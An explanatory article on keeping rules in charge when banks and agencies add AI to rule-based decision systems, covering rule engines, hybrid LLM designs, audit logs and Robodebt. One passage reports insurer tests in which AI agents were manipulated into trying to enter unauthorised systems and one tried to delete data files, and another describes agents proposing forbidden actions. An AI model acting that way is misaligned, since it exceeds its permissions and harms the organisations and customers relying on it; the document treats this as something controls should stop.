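# Augmenting or replacing rule-based decision systems with AI in regulated settings

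## What does it mean to augment or replace a rule-based system?

A rule-based decision system is software that decides a case by checking its facts against explicit conditions that people have written and approved. Banks use these systems to screen loan applications, tax software makers to compute what a person owes, and public agencies to work out who qualifies for a benefit. The component that does the checking is called the rule engine. It always produces the same output from the same facts and rules, and anyone who can read the rules can find out why.

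An organisation can augment a system like this with artificial intelligence, for example to extract facts from applicants' paperwork, or replace the rules by letting the AI make the decision. *Verdict Without the Rule* (2026), a study of language models in compliance work, describes systems already in production whose decisions have legal consequences.

### How a rule engine works

A rule specifies a result that follows if a condition holds. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) divides a rule-based system into a knowledge base, which stores the rules, and an inference engine, which applies them to a case. This separation lets people change a rule without rewriting the inference engine.

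Suppose Nora asks a bank to lend her $18,000 over four years. She is 34, earns $4,000 a month, already pays $900 a month on other debts, has worked in her current job for 14 months and has missed no payments in the past year. The loan would cost her $450 a month. The bank has six rules.

| Rule | Condition | Result | Nora's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Applicant is under 18 | Decline | 34, no match |
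| Loan cap | Loan exceeds five times monthly income | Decline | $18,000 against a cap of $20,000, no match |
| Debt ratio | Every application | Divide monthly debt payments, new loan included, by monthly income | $1,350 / $4,000 = 33.75% |
| Debt ceiling | Debt ratio is above 40% | Decline | 33.75%, no match |
| Job tenure | Under 24 months in current job | Refer to an underwriter, an employee who judges loans | 14 months, match |
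| Clean record | Debt ratio is 40% or less and no missed payments in the past year | Approve | Match |

The debt-ratio rule only produces a new fact, a ratio of 33.75%, which the debt-ceiling and clean-record rules then use. Working from known facts towards a conclusion in this way is called forward chaining. An engine can also use backward chaining, which starts from a goal. To establish whether Nora qualifies for approval, it finds the rules that end in approval, then identifies the facts those rules need and requests only those.

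Nora's application matches both the job-tenure rule and the clean-record rule, which give different results. The bank resolves the conflict by ranking decline above refer and refer above approve, so her application goes to an underwriter.

People often write such rules as a decision table, with one rule per row. A setting called the hit policy determines what happens when several rows match. Oracle's *Configure a Hit Policy* describes four settings that return a single result. "Unique" allows only one row to match, so Nora's overlapping rows would be a mistake in the table. "Any" allows several matches if they all give the same result. "Priority" returns the highest-ranking result, as Nora's bank does, and "first" returns the result of the earliest matching row. Under "first", moving the clean-record row above the job-tenure row would turn Nora's referral into an approval without any change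 to the conditions. The software company Red Hat discourages "first" tables in its development notes, partly because their meaning depends on row order. "Unique" is the default in the rule engine from Camunda, another vendor.

Rules change, so the bank numbers and dates each version of the set. Suppose version 12 contains the 24-month job-tenure rule and version 13 cuts the requirement to 12 months. Under version 13, Nora would get her loan outright. If she complains about the earlier delay, the bank can run version 12 on her stored facts to reproduce the referral and identify the row that caused it. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) compares four kinds of decision system by the evidence they leave for an investigator. Rule engines do best, fully providing five of the six types of record by design. The sixth, which covers timing and tampering, is incomplete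 because a bank needs separate logging to prove that nobody altered the record afterwards. The comparison is based on system designs and includes no measurements of live systems.

### From MYCIN to business rules

In 1972, researchers at Stanford began work on MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on which antibiotics to give for serious infections. It worked mainly by backward chaining, asking the doctor questions as it went. Its rules were mostly judgements about evidence, and they included numbers, called certainty factors, that indicated the strength of a conclusion. *The Promises and Perils of Modelling Medical Reasoning* (1999) describes this mixture of rules and numbers as a forerunner of later probabilistic methods.

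MYCIN gave good advice. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, collected prescriptions for ten difficult meningitis cases from MYCIN and from human prescribers, then had eight outside specialists rate them without knowing that a computer had produced any. The specialists found 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, against an average of 55.5% for five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty. Ten cases is a small sample, but the result doesn't suggest that the rules failed. But no hospital ever used MYCIN routinely. *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, a chapter by its builders, attributes this to practical obstacles. A consultation could take half an hour or more, and doctors would have had to retype laboratory results that other computers already held. The team stopped active work on the program in 1978, and within five years new antibiotics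 had made its rules badly out of date.

MYCIN's builders had to get their rules from specialists. Legislation is already written down, which removes most of that work. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) translated much of a 1981 citizenship law into Prolog, a programming language that works by logical inference. The Act's opening provision makes a person born in the United Kingdom a citizen if either parent was then a citizen or settled in the country. The matching rule in the program had conditions for the place and date of birth and for a qualifying parent, which further rules defined. In a sample session, the program confirmed that Peter, born on 3 May 1983, was a citizen. When it prompted for the name of Peter's father, the user could type "why" to see the rules that made the question relevant. Typing "how" after the verdict showed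 the steps that led to it.

Sadri, then a student, encoded about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in two months without expert legal help. The demonstration system ran about 150 rules, and the complete Act came to about 500. Some difficulties came from the law itself. Where the Act required "good character", the program assumed it and returned a conditional answer, such as "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." The Act also presumes that a newborn found abandoned has a qualifying parent unless someone shows otherwise. Encoding that presumption revealed that the drafters had made no provision for parents who turn up later and do not qualify.

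Sergot and colleagues suggested that banks could do the same with their charges, and airlines with their refunds. Commercial rule engines now do this kind of work. The Object Management Group, a standards body, publishes *Decision Model and Notation* (2024), a common format for decision tables and the links between them, now at version 1.5. Its copyright holders include IBM, the credit-scoring company Fair Isaac and the US Department of Veterans Affairs, though this range of organisations doesn't show how many decisions use it. Red Hat's manual for the standard, *Decision Model and Notation (DMN)*, uses loan prequalification as an example. According to *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026), New Zealand, France and Germany have backed programmes since 2020 that turn legislation into machine-executable rules.

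### Scores and language models

Expert systems like MYCIN fell out of favour, in part because people cannot always explain their own reasoning, and programs that learn from examples replaced them. A machine-learning score is a number that estimates the likelihood of an outcome, such as default or fraud, based on past cases. To build one, a lender might take 50,000 old loans, record what it knew about each borrower at the time and whether the borrower repaid, and fit a formula that predicts repayment from the borrower information. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan distinguish this from automating existing rules because it changes what people deliberate about. A committee writing lending rules debates which criteria matter and how much, whereas a team building a score mainly debates what to predict, here repayment, and the weights are then calculated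 from the data.

A language model is an AI system trained on text that can read documents, apply instructions and write answers. Simpson and colleagues, whose company sells a rule engine, acknowledge that such models can read the British Nationality Act and explain it in plain English. A bank could put its lending policy into the instructions, add Nora's file and get back an answer with reasons. But those reasons are also generated text, and an auditor cannot trace the answer to a row in a table. *RuleChef* (2026) says the wider shift from hand-written patterns to learned models moved decision logic into parameters that are difficult to audit or edit. It proposes having a language model draft explicit rules from examples and then running those rules without the model.

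### Authority

Whether AI augments or replaces a rule-based system depends on which component has authority, meaning that its output determines the outcome when components disagree. Augmentation adds an AI component but leaves authority with the rules. Replacement transfers that authority to an AI component, even if some rules remain. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) catalogues thirteen possible arrangements for language models alone.

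In a mild form of augmentation, the rules refer Nora's application and a language model writes the letter telling her so. A bad letter could mislead her about the reason, but it could not change the result.

The bank might go further and have the model extract her income and starting date from her payslips and employment contract. The rules still decide whether to approve the loan, but they now depend on facts the model supplies. If the model gets the starting date wrong by a year, the engine receives 26 months of employment instead of 14 and wrongly approves the loan, even though every rule worked correctly. This counts as augmentation, but the bank needs some check on the facts, such as requiring that the extracted date appear in the contract.

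Next, the bank could use AI only for cases the rules leave open, such as Nora's, which the job-tenure rule sends to an underwriter. If the model recommends approval and the underwriter makes the decision, the model only advises. If the model's approval takes effect without the underwriter's review, the model has replaced the underwriter. The rules' role is unchanged, because they never settled these cases.

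At the far end, a model receives the whole file and returns the decision. The bank may keep the age rule and the loan cap as hard gates (rules that block or force an outcome regardless of what the AI component produces), but it has still replaced the other rules.

Systems that use scores are harder to classify as augmented or replaced. Suppose the bank keeps all six rules and adds a seventh that declines anyone with a score below 600. Nora scores 585 and the bank turns her down. A rule declined her, so the bank can truthfully describe its system as rule-based. But the model produced the score that separates her from an applicant who scores 615, and that score alone was enough to decline her. Imagine 1,000 applicants, of whom the original rules decline 50 and the score rule declines another 250. The model has then selected five of every six people the bank rejects. The bank influences how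 many people it turns away by setting the threshold, but the score determines which ones. The EU's Court of Justice followed similar reasoning in 2023, when it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

When low-scoring applicants are sent to an underwriter instead of being declined, the model can no longer reject anyone, but it can still approve applicants without human review. Solozobov gives the example of a payment with a fraud score of 0.72 under a rule that sends scores of 0.75 or higher to a reviewer. The payment goes through without review and later proves fraudulent. The score therefore determined the outcome, even though the system's stated purpose was to bring in human review. To find out whether the model scored the payment badly or the bank set the threshold in the wrong place, an investigator would need logs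 of the score, the threshold and the payment's path through the rules.

### Defining rules and proxy rules

How much it matters when a model replaces a rule depends on the rule's purpose. A defining rule determines the correct answer. The Nationality Act's provision on birth is a defining rule because there is no separate fact about citizenship for it to match. The bank's loan cap is another. A proxy rule stands in for a fact that can't be observed directly. The job-tenure rule stands in for whether Nora's income will last, and an alert on cash deposits above a threshold stands in for whether a customer is laundering money.

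*Major Lessons from This Work*, a review of MYCIN by its builders, notes that the system used the same if-then format for definitions (all *E. coli* are gram-negative rods), statistical correlations (meningitis outbreaks go with crowded housing) and rules of thumb drawn from experience. The program performed well without distinguishing between them, but its builders came to think that separating them would make the rules easier to maintain and understand.

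If a model's answer to whether Nora may borrow $21,000 conflicts with the loan cap, the model is wrong, however much data it was trained on. A replacement for a defining rule can at best match it every time, which a rule engine already does with little computation. AI can still help apply such a rule by extracting the facts or suggesting how to read a phrase like "good character". It might also catch errors in how the rule was coded. Barocas and colleagues warn that programmers make mistakes when they turn policy into code, and that they sometimes settle ambiguities without authorisation.

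The bank can check a proxy rule against the outcome it stands in for. It can look at past borrowers who had been in their jobs for 14 months and see how many repaid. If a model predicts repayment better than job tenure does, keeping the rule leads to avoidable errors, including false positives, where the bank wrongly delays or refuses an applicant. Evidence can therefore justify replacing a proxy rule with a model. But that evidence is incomplete, because the bank never learns whether the people it declined would have repaid. The outcome in the data may also be a proxy, as when police forces predict arrests because no one can observe all crime.

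Some rules change type. A 40% debt ceiling may start as a bank's guess about who can keep up with repayments, but if a regulator makes it binding, the bank has to treat it as defining who qualifies, regardless of its own data. In other cases, nobody recorded which type was meant. Barocas and colleagues discuss a study by Rebecca Johnson and Simone Zhang, who found that housing authorities rank veterans above households with especially heavy rents, and that rule makers rarely gave their reasons. If veteran status is meant as a sign of need, it is a poor one, and a model that predicts need would probably do better. If the authorities meant to reward military service, the rule defines who comes first, and the same model would rank the wrong people first.

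## How can AI be added while the rules keep the final say?

To use a language model without giving it authority, a bank has to control how the model's output reaches the decision. Handschuh and colleagues at the University of St. Gallen describe thirteen arrangements in which the rules call the model when needed and then check its reply. Eleven come from applications of the group's own rule engine, FrameX, and two from hackathon entries. In most published systems, the model instead runs the process and calls other software as a tool. The St. Gallen group put the rules in charge so that an organisation can account for each decision.

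### How a model's answer reaches the rules

The catalogue builds every arrangement from four moves: request, receipt, accept and ask. Suppose the bank needs the date Nora started her job, and she has uploaded her employment contract. If an application has a contract but no start date, a rule issues a request containing everything the model will see. A separate program, the host, sends the request to the model and records the reply as a receipt, a set of dated facts about that request. An acceptance rule then makes the reported date a fact about Nora, rejects it with a reason, or leaves her start date unknown. If the date stays unknown, another rule can ask a person, whose answer comes back as a new receipt.

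Five conditions, which the catalogue calls invariants, always hold. The engine treats model text as data, so it never runs a rule written by a model until that rule passes a check. The host stores every answer with its date, prompt, model and inputs. Rules determine whether a statement counts, what happens next and when a task is complete. They accept statements on evidence they can check, such as a quotation found in the source, and not on the model's stated confidence, which is only recorded. Finally, the system distinguishes between a failed call, a reply in the wrong format, a judgement of "unclear" and an unknown fact. If a bank lumps these together, it can mistake an outage at its model supplier for a sign that an applicant has no job.

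### Reading, drafting and translating

The bank asks the model to report Nora's start date and quote the exact words it relied on. The host searches the contract for those words. The acceptance rule admits the date if the host found the quotation and if an employment contract is a document type that can establish a start date. The same date in a covering letter would fail the second test. The catalogue calls this arrangement "Model as Sensor".

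The quotation check catches invented statements, but it doesn't show whether the model picked the right statement from the contract. Nora's contract might include the dates she signed it, started work and finishes probation. If the model wrongly reports the signing date, its quotation can still be exact. Handschuh and colleagues call this failure "plausible but wrong", and no check on the reply alone can detect it. The bank needs to compare the reply with payroll records, or with an answer from a second model or a person. If two models give different dates, the rules mark the date as unclear and pass it on instead of choosing one. The check also has to suit the model, because a strict quotation rule can reject correct values from a small model that copies text inaccurately.

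A model can also draft rules. Suppose the bank's credit committee decides that applicants with less than 12 months in their job should go to an underwriter. The model receives that sentence, a list of terms it may use and the only conclusion its rule may draw. A checking program confirms that the draft is valid and uses only those terms. It then runs the draft on a copy of the system, against test cases the model has not seen, and reports which decisions would change. If the draft fails, the program returns it with an error message and the model tries again, up to a fixed limit. Error messages that explain the fix ("separate with a semicolon, not a comma") work better than ones that only identify the fault. A draft that passes becomes a recommendation, and a person decides whether to adopt it.

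Once adopted, the rule runs without the model, as in the RuleChef proposal, so the bank can change model suppliers without changing any decisions. But a draft can pass every test and still be wrong in a case no test covers. Suppose the model writes "12 months or less" instead of "less than 12 months". Test cases with 6, 14 and 30 months would all pass, but the rule would mistakenly send everyone with exactly 12 months to an underwriter. Drafting takes little effort, and most of the work moves to writing good test cases and checking the results. A second model can help by comparing the changed decisions with the committee's stated reasons, though its output can only prompt a review.

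Models can also translate between people and rules. An employee types "Can Nora have $18,000 over four years?", and the model turns this into a call with four fields: the operation, the applicant, the amount and the term. The system runs the call only if every field has a permitted value, and otherwise names the field that failed. The rules determine the decision, and a second model call states it in a sentence. The host checks that the sentence contains the decision word, but a search for "approved" also succeeds on "not approved", so the catalogue recommends also asking for the decision in a separate field and checking that it exactly matches the rules' decision.

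If the model mistranslates a question, the rules can give a correct answer to the wrong one. Suppose Nora asks whether she would qualify after paying off her car loan. If the model drops that condition, the rules will assess her with the loan included. The main safeguard is to show her the translated question before she relies on the answer. The model can also make mistakes when it writes the reply, such as changing an amount or adding a reason the rules never used. To catch these, a different model that sees only the reply can extract its facts, which the rules then compare with the originals. Where the wording is predictable, a fixed template avoids these mistakes.

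### Proposing actions and handling open cases

An AI agent, a model that takes actions as well as answering questions, needs limits on what it can do. Suppose one is helping with Nora's referral. It could look up the lending policy, ask her for another payslip or send her a loan offer, but the bank permits only the first two. If the model proposes sending an offer, the rules block it and the reason goes into the model's next prompt. A step limit stops it from trying indefinitely. The task counts as complete only when the rules find recorded evidence that it is, so they check the model's report that it has finished like any other proposal. Aircraft designers use run-time monitors in a similar way to confine complex flight software.

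These rules limit the damage from the model's bad choices but don't prevent them. The model could still ask Nora for a payslip she has already sent. Rules also cover only the failures their writers foresaw. A $500 limit on refunds doesn't stop forty refunds of $499, nearly $20,000 in all, unless another rule caps the total.

A bank can also limit the model to advising on cases where the rules give an unknown or conflicting result. An underwriter then receives the model's assessment as a note in the file. Handschuh and colleagues warn against using the model's own confidence to choose which cases it handles, since a model can be confident and wrong. If the same assessment keeps recurring, the bank can turn it into a draft rule to reduce the number of cases the rules can't settle.

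The assessment may be wrong and still persuade the underwriter. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (Suzuki, 2026) cites regulators' warnings that even experts rely too much on automated suggestions. An underwriter who approves whatever the note recommends lets the model decide, regardless of what the design document specifies. The arrangement also can't correct mistakes in the rules. If the debt ceiling rules out a junior doctor whose salary is about to double, the model never receives her file. The evidence for this arrangement and for the permission checks on agents is thin. The catalogue contains one demonstration run of each, and no measurement isolates the effect of either.

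### When the strictest check wins

A payment desk may want several checks on every transfer. Rules can compare the amount with a limit and the recipient with a list of blocked accounts, but they can't interpret a message such as "the CEO approved it by phone, do not call back". A model can interpret the message but may miss the limit. The catalogue's "Fail-Safe Union" ranks the outcomes as release, hold and block, then takes the strictest one that any check returns, so no check can loosen another's result. If the model returns nothing, or anything other than these three outcomes, the system counts it as a hold, so an outage stops payments instead of letting them through. The system also records which check set the outcome.

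Each added check brings its own false positives. If three independent checks each wrongly flag 2% of good payments, about 94.1% of good payments pass all three (0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98), and the desk holds the other 5.9%. Out of 10,000 good payments, that makes 588 holds instead of the 200 from a single check. At ten minutes each, the extra 388 take staff about 65 hours to clear. Ten such checks would hold 18.3% of good payments. To keep the total at 2% with three checks, each could wrongly flag only about 0.67%. Checks that flag the same payments add fewer holds, so the total for three 2% checks ranges from 2% if they all flag the same good payments to 6% if they never flag the same one.

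Extra checks also help more when they catch errors the model misses. One hackathon team built an agent to process 500 synthetic invoices, 300 of which it should have refused. The model alone paid 178 of the 300, and code checks alone paid 89. When either could block a payment, the combined system paid none of the 300 but held 7 of the 200 legitimate invoices. If the model and the code had missed invoices independently, about 53 would have got past both, so they evidently tended to miss different ones. The zero probably overstates how well the design works, because in a blind run before the team added further checks, the combined system paid 29 out of 600. Handschuh and colleagues took these figures from the team's files and did not rerun the tests.

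The design makes sense when a wrong hold does much less harm than a wrong release. It would be dangerous on an emergency line, where holding back a call is itself harmful. A desk that must keep working during an outage can use the rules' decision alone and record that the model was unavailable.

The union also lets the model overrule the rules in one direction, by blocking a payment that every rule would release. To leave the final say with the rules and staff, the desk should limit the model to "hold" at most and have a person review the payments it holds.

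### Which rule comes first?

The union ranks outcomes by severity. A bank can instead rank its rules by where they come from. Zhong (2026), in *AI-Assisted Workflow Optimization and Automation in the Compliance Technology Field*, describes a stack with legal constraints at the top, internal policies in the middle and model scores at the bottom. A match with a legal constraint overrides the score. For Nora's bank, using version 13 of its rules and an added score, the order might look like this:

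```
decide(applicant):

    # 1. Legal prohibition
    if on_sanctions_list or age < 18:       return DECLINE, "law"
    if any fact the rules need is unknown:  return REFER,   "missing fact"

    # 2. Internal policy
    if loan > 5 * monthly_income:           return DECLINE, "loan cap"
    if debt_ratio > 40%:                    return DECLINE, "debt ceiling"
    if months_in_job < 12:                  return REFER,   "job tenure"
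    if missed_payments_past_year > 0:       return REFER,   "missed payment"

    # 3. Model score
    if score is missing:                    return REFER,   "no score"
    if score < 600:                         return REFER,   "low score"
    return APPROVE, "all checks passed"
```

The program stops at the first line that applies. Nora passes the legal and policy checks, since version 13 requires only 12 months in her job, and the program then refers her to an underwriter because her score is 585. If she asked for $21,000, the program would decline her under the loan cap before it reached her score, so even an 800 would make no difference. The line about unknown facts comes after the legal test so that a sanctioned applicant who leaves the income box blank is still refused rather than referred.

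Ranking by source and ranking by severity give different results when a higher layer is lenient. Suppose the bank's policy guarantees renewal to customers with ten years of clean repayments, and the model gives one of them a low score of 400. If policy outranks the score, the customer gets the loan. If the strictest outcome wins, the file goes to an underwriter. The guarantee should win if the bank meant it as a promise, which makes it a defining rule. If the bank was only guessing that such customers are safe, the guarantee is a proxy rule, and the low score is a reason to review the case.

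The legal layer may also be less firm than it appears. Names rarely match a sanctions list exactly, so software scores their similarity and counts scores above a threshold as matches. In one of Zhong's examples, a European payment firm adjusts this threshold when false positives rise, which changes which names it flags even though its legal rules stay the same. Zhong's examples are illustrations with little data behind them, but any bank that screens names by similarity faces this problem.

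### What must the log hold?

To replay Nora's referral a year later, the bank needs the facts, rules and model output exactly as they stood. These records often sit in different places, with scores in the model's software, matched rules in the rule engine and server activity in monitoring tools. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, looked at more than 25 logging formats, found none that covered every layer, and proposed a single record for each decision. Combined with the catalogue's requirements for model answers, the record would hold:

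- the facts the rules used, with the source and version of each
- the versions of the rules, lists, thresholds and settings in force
- every rule evaluated, in order, with its result
- every model answer in full, with the model version, prompt, inputs, date and the results of any checks
- the method that combined the rules with the model's output, such as the order of precedence
- the outcome and, if a person overrode it, the original result and that person's role, reason and time of action
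- a timestamp, a sequence number and a hash (a short code computed from a record's contents) of the previous record, which exposes later tampering

The log should record the model's actual answer because asking again may produce a different one. Suzuki tested this by sending 70 requests to 14 commercial deployments of language models, repeating each request five times on each of two days. Each request asked the model to judge whether medical-device documents met a requirement. Every deployment varied its output on at least one request, and 12 changed the verdict, such as from "satisfied" to "not satisfied". The supporting evidence varied even more. Within one day, Claude Opus 5.5 changed its verdict on 11 of the 70 requests and the passages it cited on 23.

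Setting a model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero doesn't reliably make its answers repeatable. Eight of the deployments rejected the setting, and one that accepted it still changed four verdicts. *LLM Output Drift* (2025), a study of financial tasks, found that at temperature zero two small models gave identical answers every time, while the much larger GPT-OSS-120B did so only 12.5% of the time. Suzuki got identical output from a system he hosted himself, but he had to keep the type of graphics processor and the server's settings constant, and customers of a commercial service can't see either. Storing the answer is simpler. FrameX reuses the stored answer when an identical request comes up, so the bank can replay a decision without calling the model.

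Some logs look complete but don't hold enough to replay a decision. Solozobov's schema permits thinner records for low-risk decisions, and the thinnest can omit the rules evaluated and the model's output, so they show that a decision was made but not how. The schema also recommends storing personal data as hashes. A hash can confirm that a payslip is the one the system used but can't recreate it, so the bank must keep the payslip too.

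The bank also has to keep its records for long enough. FINRA's *GenAI*, guidance from the body that oversees US brokerage firms, suggests storing prompts and outputs and tracking the model version used. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk systems, kept for at least six months. The Act takes full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025). Nora's loan would run for four years, so a bank that kept its logs for only six months could be unable to explain its decision while she was still making payments.

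Even a perfect replay can't show that the decision was right. Solozobov describes a payment whose fraud score should have been 0.85 but came out at 0.62 because the system used stale data. The log correctly records 0.62, and every replay will reproduce it.

### Designs that only look safe

The catalogue also describes five faulty designs that pass review because each resembles a sound one. In a "Prose Policy", the rules exist only as sentences in a prompt. Nora's bank might replace its debt-ceiling rule with an instruction to the model to decline anyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of income. The model may well follow the instruction. In the St. Gallen tests, a model with a short set of rules did about as well alone as with a rule engine.

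The bank can test such a policy by running the prompt on old cases and counting the mistakes, so Handschuh and colleagues go too far when they write that nothing can test it. But the bank can't test one sentence in isolation, because editing that sentence may change how the model applies the others. Nor can the bank tell from an answer which sentence produced it. The catalogue's remedy is to have the model draft proper rules for a person to adopt, and to put in each prompt only what that step needs.

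A "Decorative Check" runs and appears in the log but has no effect on the outcome. For example, a bank might record a failed validation and let the payment through anyway. An auditor who sees a validation result on every record could easily mistake the check for a safeguard.

The catalogue's sample program for reading documents has a gap like this. The host records whether the quotation occurs in the document and whether the reported value occurs in the quotation, but the acceptance rule uses only the first result. A model could quote "employment begins on 1 October 2025", report 1 October 2024, and have the date accepted, which would credit Nora with an extra year in her job. A bank can find such gaps by feeding in cases that should fail each check and seeing whether the outcome changes.

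A "Silent Rule Override" occurs when code outside the rules changes a model's reply before it reaches them. Handschuh and colleagues found one in a system built for comparison at the hackathon, where the code recorded "yes" when it could not reach the model. Only this false answer reached the rules, and the only trace of the change was a note in the text giving the reason. In "Self-Judge", a model marks its own answers, or a closely related model with the same prompt marks them, so the marking is likely to repeat any mistake. In a "Circular Evaluation", developers take their test cases or correct answers from the system they are testing, or choose the criteria after seeing the results.

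### Where the score meets the rule

When a rule uses a model's score, data scientists are responsible for the model and business or compliance staff for the rule, and possibly neither group understands how the two interact. Solozobov calls this join between model and rule a governance seam. Suppose the data scientists at Nora's bank release a new model that ranks applicants more accurately but gives slightly higher scores overall. With the old model, 250 of every 1,000 applicants who reached the score check fell below 600 and went to an underwriter. With the new one, only 150 do. The data scientists' tests show an improvement and the compliance team's rule hasn't changed, but another 100 of those 1,000 applicants now get loans without a review, even though nobody decided that they should.

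It may take a long time for anyone to notice. The two teams' systems often keep logs in different formats and for different periods. A fraud can take weeks to detect, and a bad loan can take years.

Automatic adjustment makes responsibility even harder to trace. In an example from Zhong, software at a UK bank lowers the threshold for manual review from 0.88 to 0.84 after a rise in false positives. A customer with a risk score of 0.86 would pass automatically before the change but go to a reviewer minutes later, though no employee chose to treat the same score differently. The meaning of a threshold can also become unclear. In one passage of Zhong's paper, sanctions matches with a confidence below 0.90 go to manual review, while in another, a similarity score of 0.86 is approved automatically because it is below 0.90.

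Solozobov's schema includes the connection between systems in the decision record. It has fields for the systems that contributed, how one used the other's output, the agreed data format and what should happen if one system fails. The bank could also tie each threshold to a model version. A rule approved for version 4 would then refer anyone scored by version 5 for review until a named person had approved the rule and the new version together. That person would be responsible for how many applicants go through without review, a number that depends on both the model and the threshold.

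## Why keep the rules in charge, and when is that a mistake?

When rules stay in charge, extra checks delay legitimate payments, staff have to write and maintain the rules, and a model that detects something the rules miss can at most trigger a review. Defenders of rules give five reasons to accept these drawbacks. Rules produce repeatable outcomes, allow each decision to be traced to a clause, can exclude some outcomes altogether, change only when someone approves the change, and come from a body that is accountable for them. All five reasons are stronger for defining rules than for proxy rules.

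### Repeatable outcomes

If a lender can give different answers to the same application, applicants have a reason to keep reapplying. Suppose a language model approves a borderline file like Nora's 30% of the time. If she submits it five times, she has an 83% chance of at least one approval (1 − 0.7⁵), while an equally risky applicant who applies once has a 30% chance. A rule engine gives both of them the same answer every time.

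But a model can be repeatable too if nobody changes it. A machine-learning score usually comes from a fixed formula, so the same facts produce the same number until the lender retrains the model, and Suzuki got identical output from a language model on hardware he controlled. Repeatability is mainly an argument against language models rented from a supplier, who may also update them without notice.

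A rule's result depends only on the inputs it specifies, which is an advantage even over a frozen language model. The debt-ceiling rule uses a single ratio, so nothing else in the file can affect its result. A model that reads the whole file may answer differently if Nora rewords her covering letter. The bank can reduce this risk by giving the model only the facts it needs.

### A trace to the clause

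The bank can identify the rule and the fact behind Nora's referral, so she can correct the fact or argue that the rule doesn't fit her case, whereas a score of 585 gives her much less to dispute.

The trace becomes less useful as the number of rules grows. Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, used a rule-based system called XCON to work out which parts each customer's order needed. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway, Bachant and Jensen, 1987) reported that XCON had about 6,200 rules and that developers changed around half of them every year. That many rules form some 19 million pairs, and any pair might interact.

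The engine could still list the rules behind any single order, but predicting how a new rule would affect all the other orders was harder. Similarly, a bank with thousands of rules may be able to explain each refusal but not describe its lending policy as a whole. Using separate tables that allow only one matching row reduces the problem, but someone has to maintain that structure.

### Outcomes that never occur

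Testing can show that a model rarely does something, but not that it never will. Suppose a bank tests a model on 3,000 loan applications from minors and it declines them all. The bank can then be 95% confident only that the model would approve fewer than about one in 1,000. If 100,000 minors apply, the model might approve up to about 100, while a rule that declines all minors would approve none.

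However, the gate checks the age in the file, which an AI can misread just as it can misread Nora's starting date. If the AI makes 1% of minors look like adults, 1,000 of the 100,000 minors will pass the gate, ten times as many as in the model's plausible worst case. The bank needs to get facts like these from a source such as an official register.

The guarantee is firmer when a rule tests what the system itself is about to do. Software has access to the amount of a payment it is about to send and the command an AI agent has issued. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes tests at a large life insurer in which AI agents could be manipulated into trying to enter unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files. A rule that denies agents permission to delete files would stop that attempt, regardless of what prompted it.

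### Change only by approval

When a bank cuts its job-tenure requirement from 24 months to 12, a committee can weigh the extra lending against the extra defaults, and the version record shows who agreed. Retraining a scoring model can move thousands of applicants across a threshold without any such discussion.

An approval process can reject bad changes to the rules, but it also slows necessary ones and does nothing to update outdated rules when nobody proposes a change. MYCIN's rules soon fell behind new antibiotics, and TD Bank left its money-laundering monitoring largely unchanged for years while the risks grew.

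The rules that go stale are mostly proxy rules, such as one that uses job tenure to predict repayment. A tax rate stays correct until the legislature changes it, but the link between job tenure and repayment can weaken without anyone noticing. Models go stale too. A frozen model reflects the years its training data came from, and one that retrains itself stays current but is no longer the model that was approved. A bank could instead keep its proxy rules and give each one an expiry date, so that someone has to check it against recent outcomes before renewing it.

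### Legitimacy and the exceptional case

A legislature that sets a benefit rate answers to voters, and a bank's credit committee answers to its board. But nobody adopted the individual weights in a trained model, however well the model predicts. For defining rules, accountability is the strongest of the five arguments, because no outside fact could show that the model's answer is better.

The argument for keeping the rules in charge is weakest in cases that nobody considered when writing them. Suppose Nora has worked at the same desk for nine years, but a larger company bought her employer 14 months ago and restarted everyone's employment record. Under the 24-month rule, she counts as a newcomer. The committee did not choose this result when it chose the rule. Aristotle argued in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that because lawmakers have to write in general terms, someone must sometimes correct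 the law by deciding as they would have if they had known of the case.

A language model could detect that Nora's contract and payroll record don't match and refer her case to a person. Letting the model waive the rule is riskier, because every applicant would have a reason to write a letter that makes their case look exceptional.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows how much harm a simple rule can do when a computer applies it faithfully. It involved no machine learning. The government wanted to recover overpaid welfare benefits, so it compared the incomes people had reported while on benefits with the yearly totals their employers had given the tax office. If the figures differed, the system asked the person to explain, sometimes about jobs held years earlier. If the person didn't reply or couldn't produce payslips, it spread the employer's total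 evenly over the period of employment, which was often a full year of 26 fortnights:

```
averaged income = annual income / 26
debt = benefit paid − benefit due on averaged income, summed over the fortnights on benefit
```

The law based each fortnight's benefit on what a person earned in that fortnight. In 2016–17, the main unemployment benefit paid a single adult about A$530 a fortnight, and they could earn A$104 a fortnight without losing any of it. The benefit then fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned between A$104 and A$254, and by 60 cents for each dollar above that.

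Suppose Liam earned A$1,600 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job and claimed the benefit for the other half. He correctly reported no income while claiming. His employer's records show A$20,800 for the year.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$1,600 | A$0 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$800 | A$800 |
| Lawful reduction in benefit | No benefit claimed | A$0 |
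| Reduction under averaging | No benefit claimed | A$402.60 |

The A$402.60 is 50% of A$150 plus 60% of A$546. Over 13 fortnights, Liam appears to owe A$5,233.80, although he owes nothing. The scheme could also add a 10% recovery fee. Averaging reliably gives the right answer only for people who earn about the same every fortnight, and many people on unemployment benefits do not.

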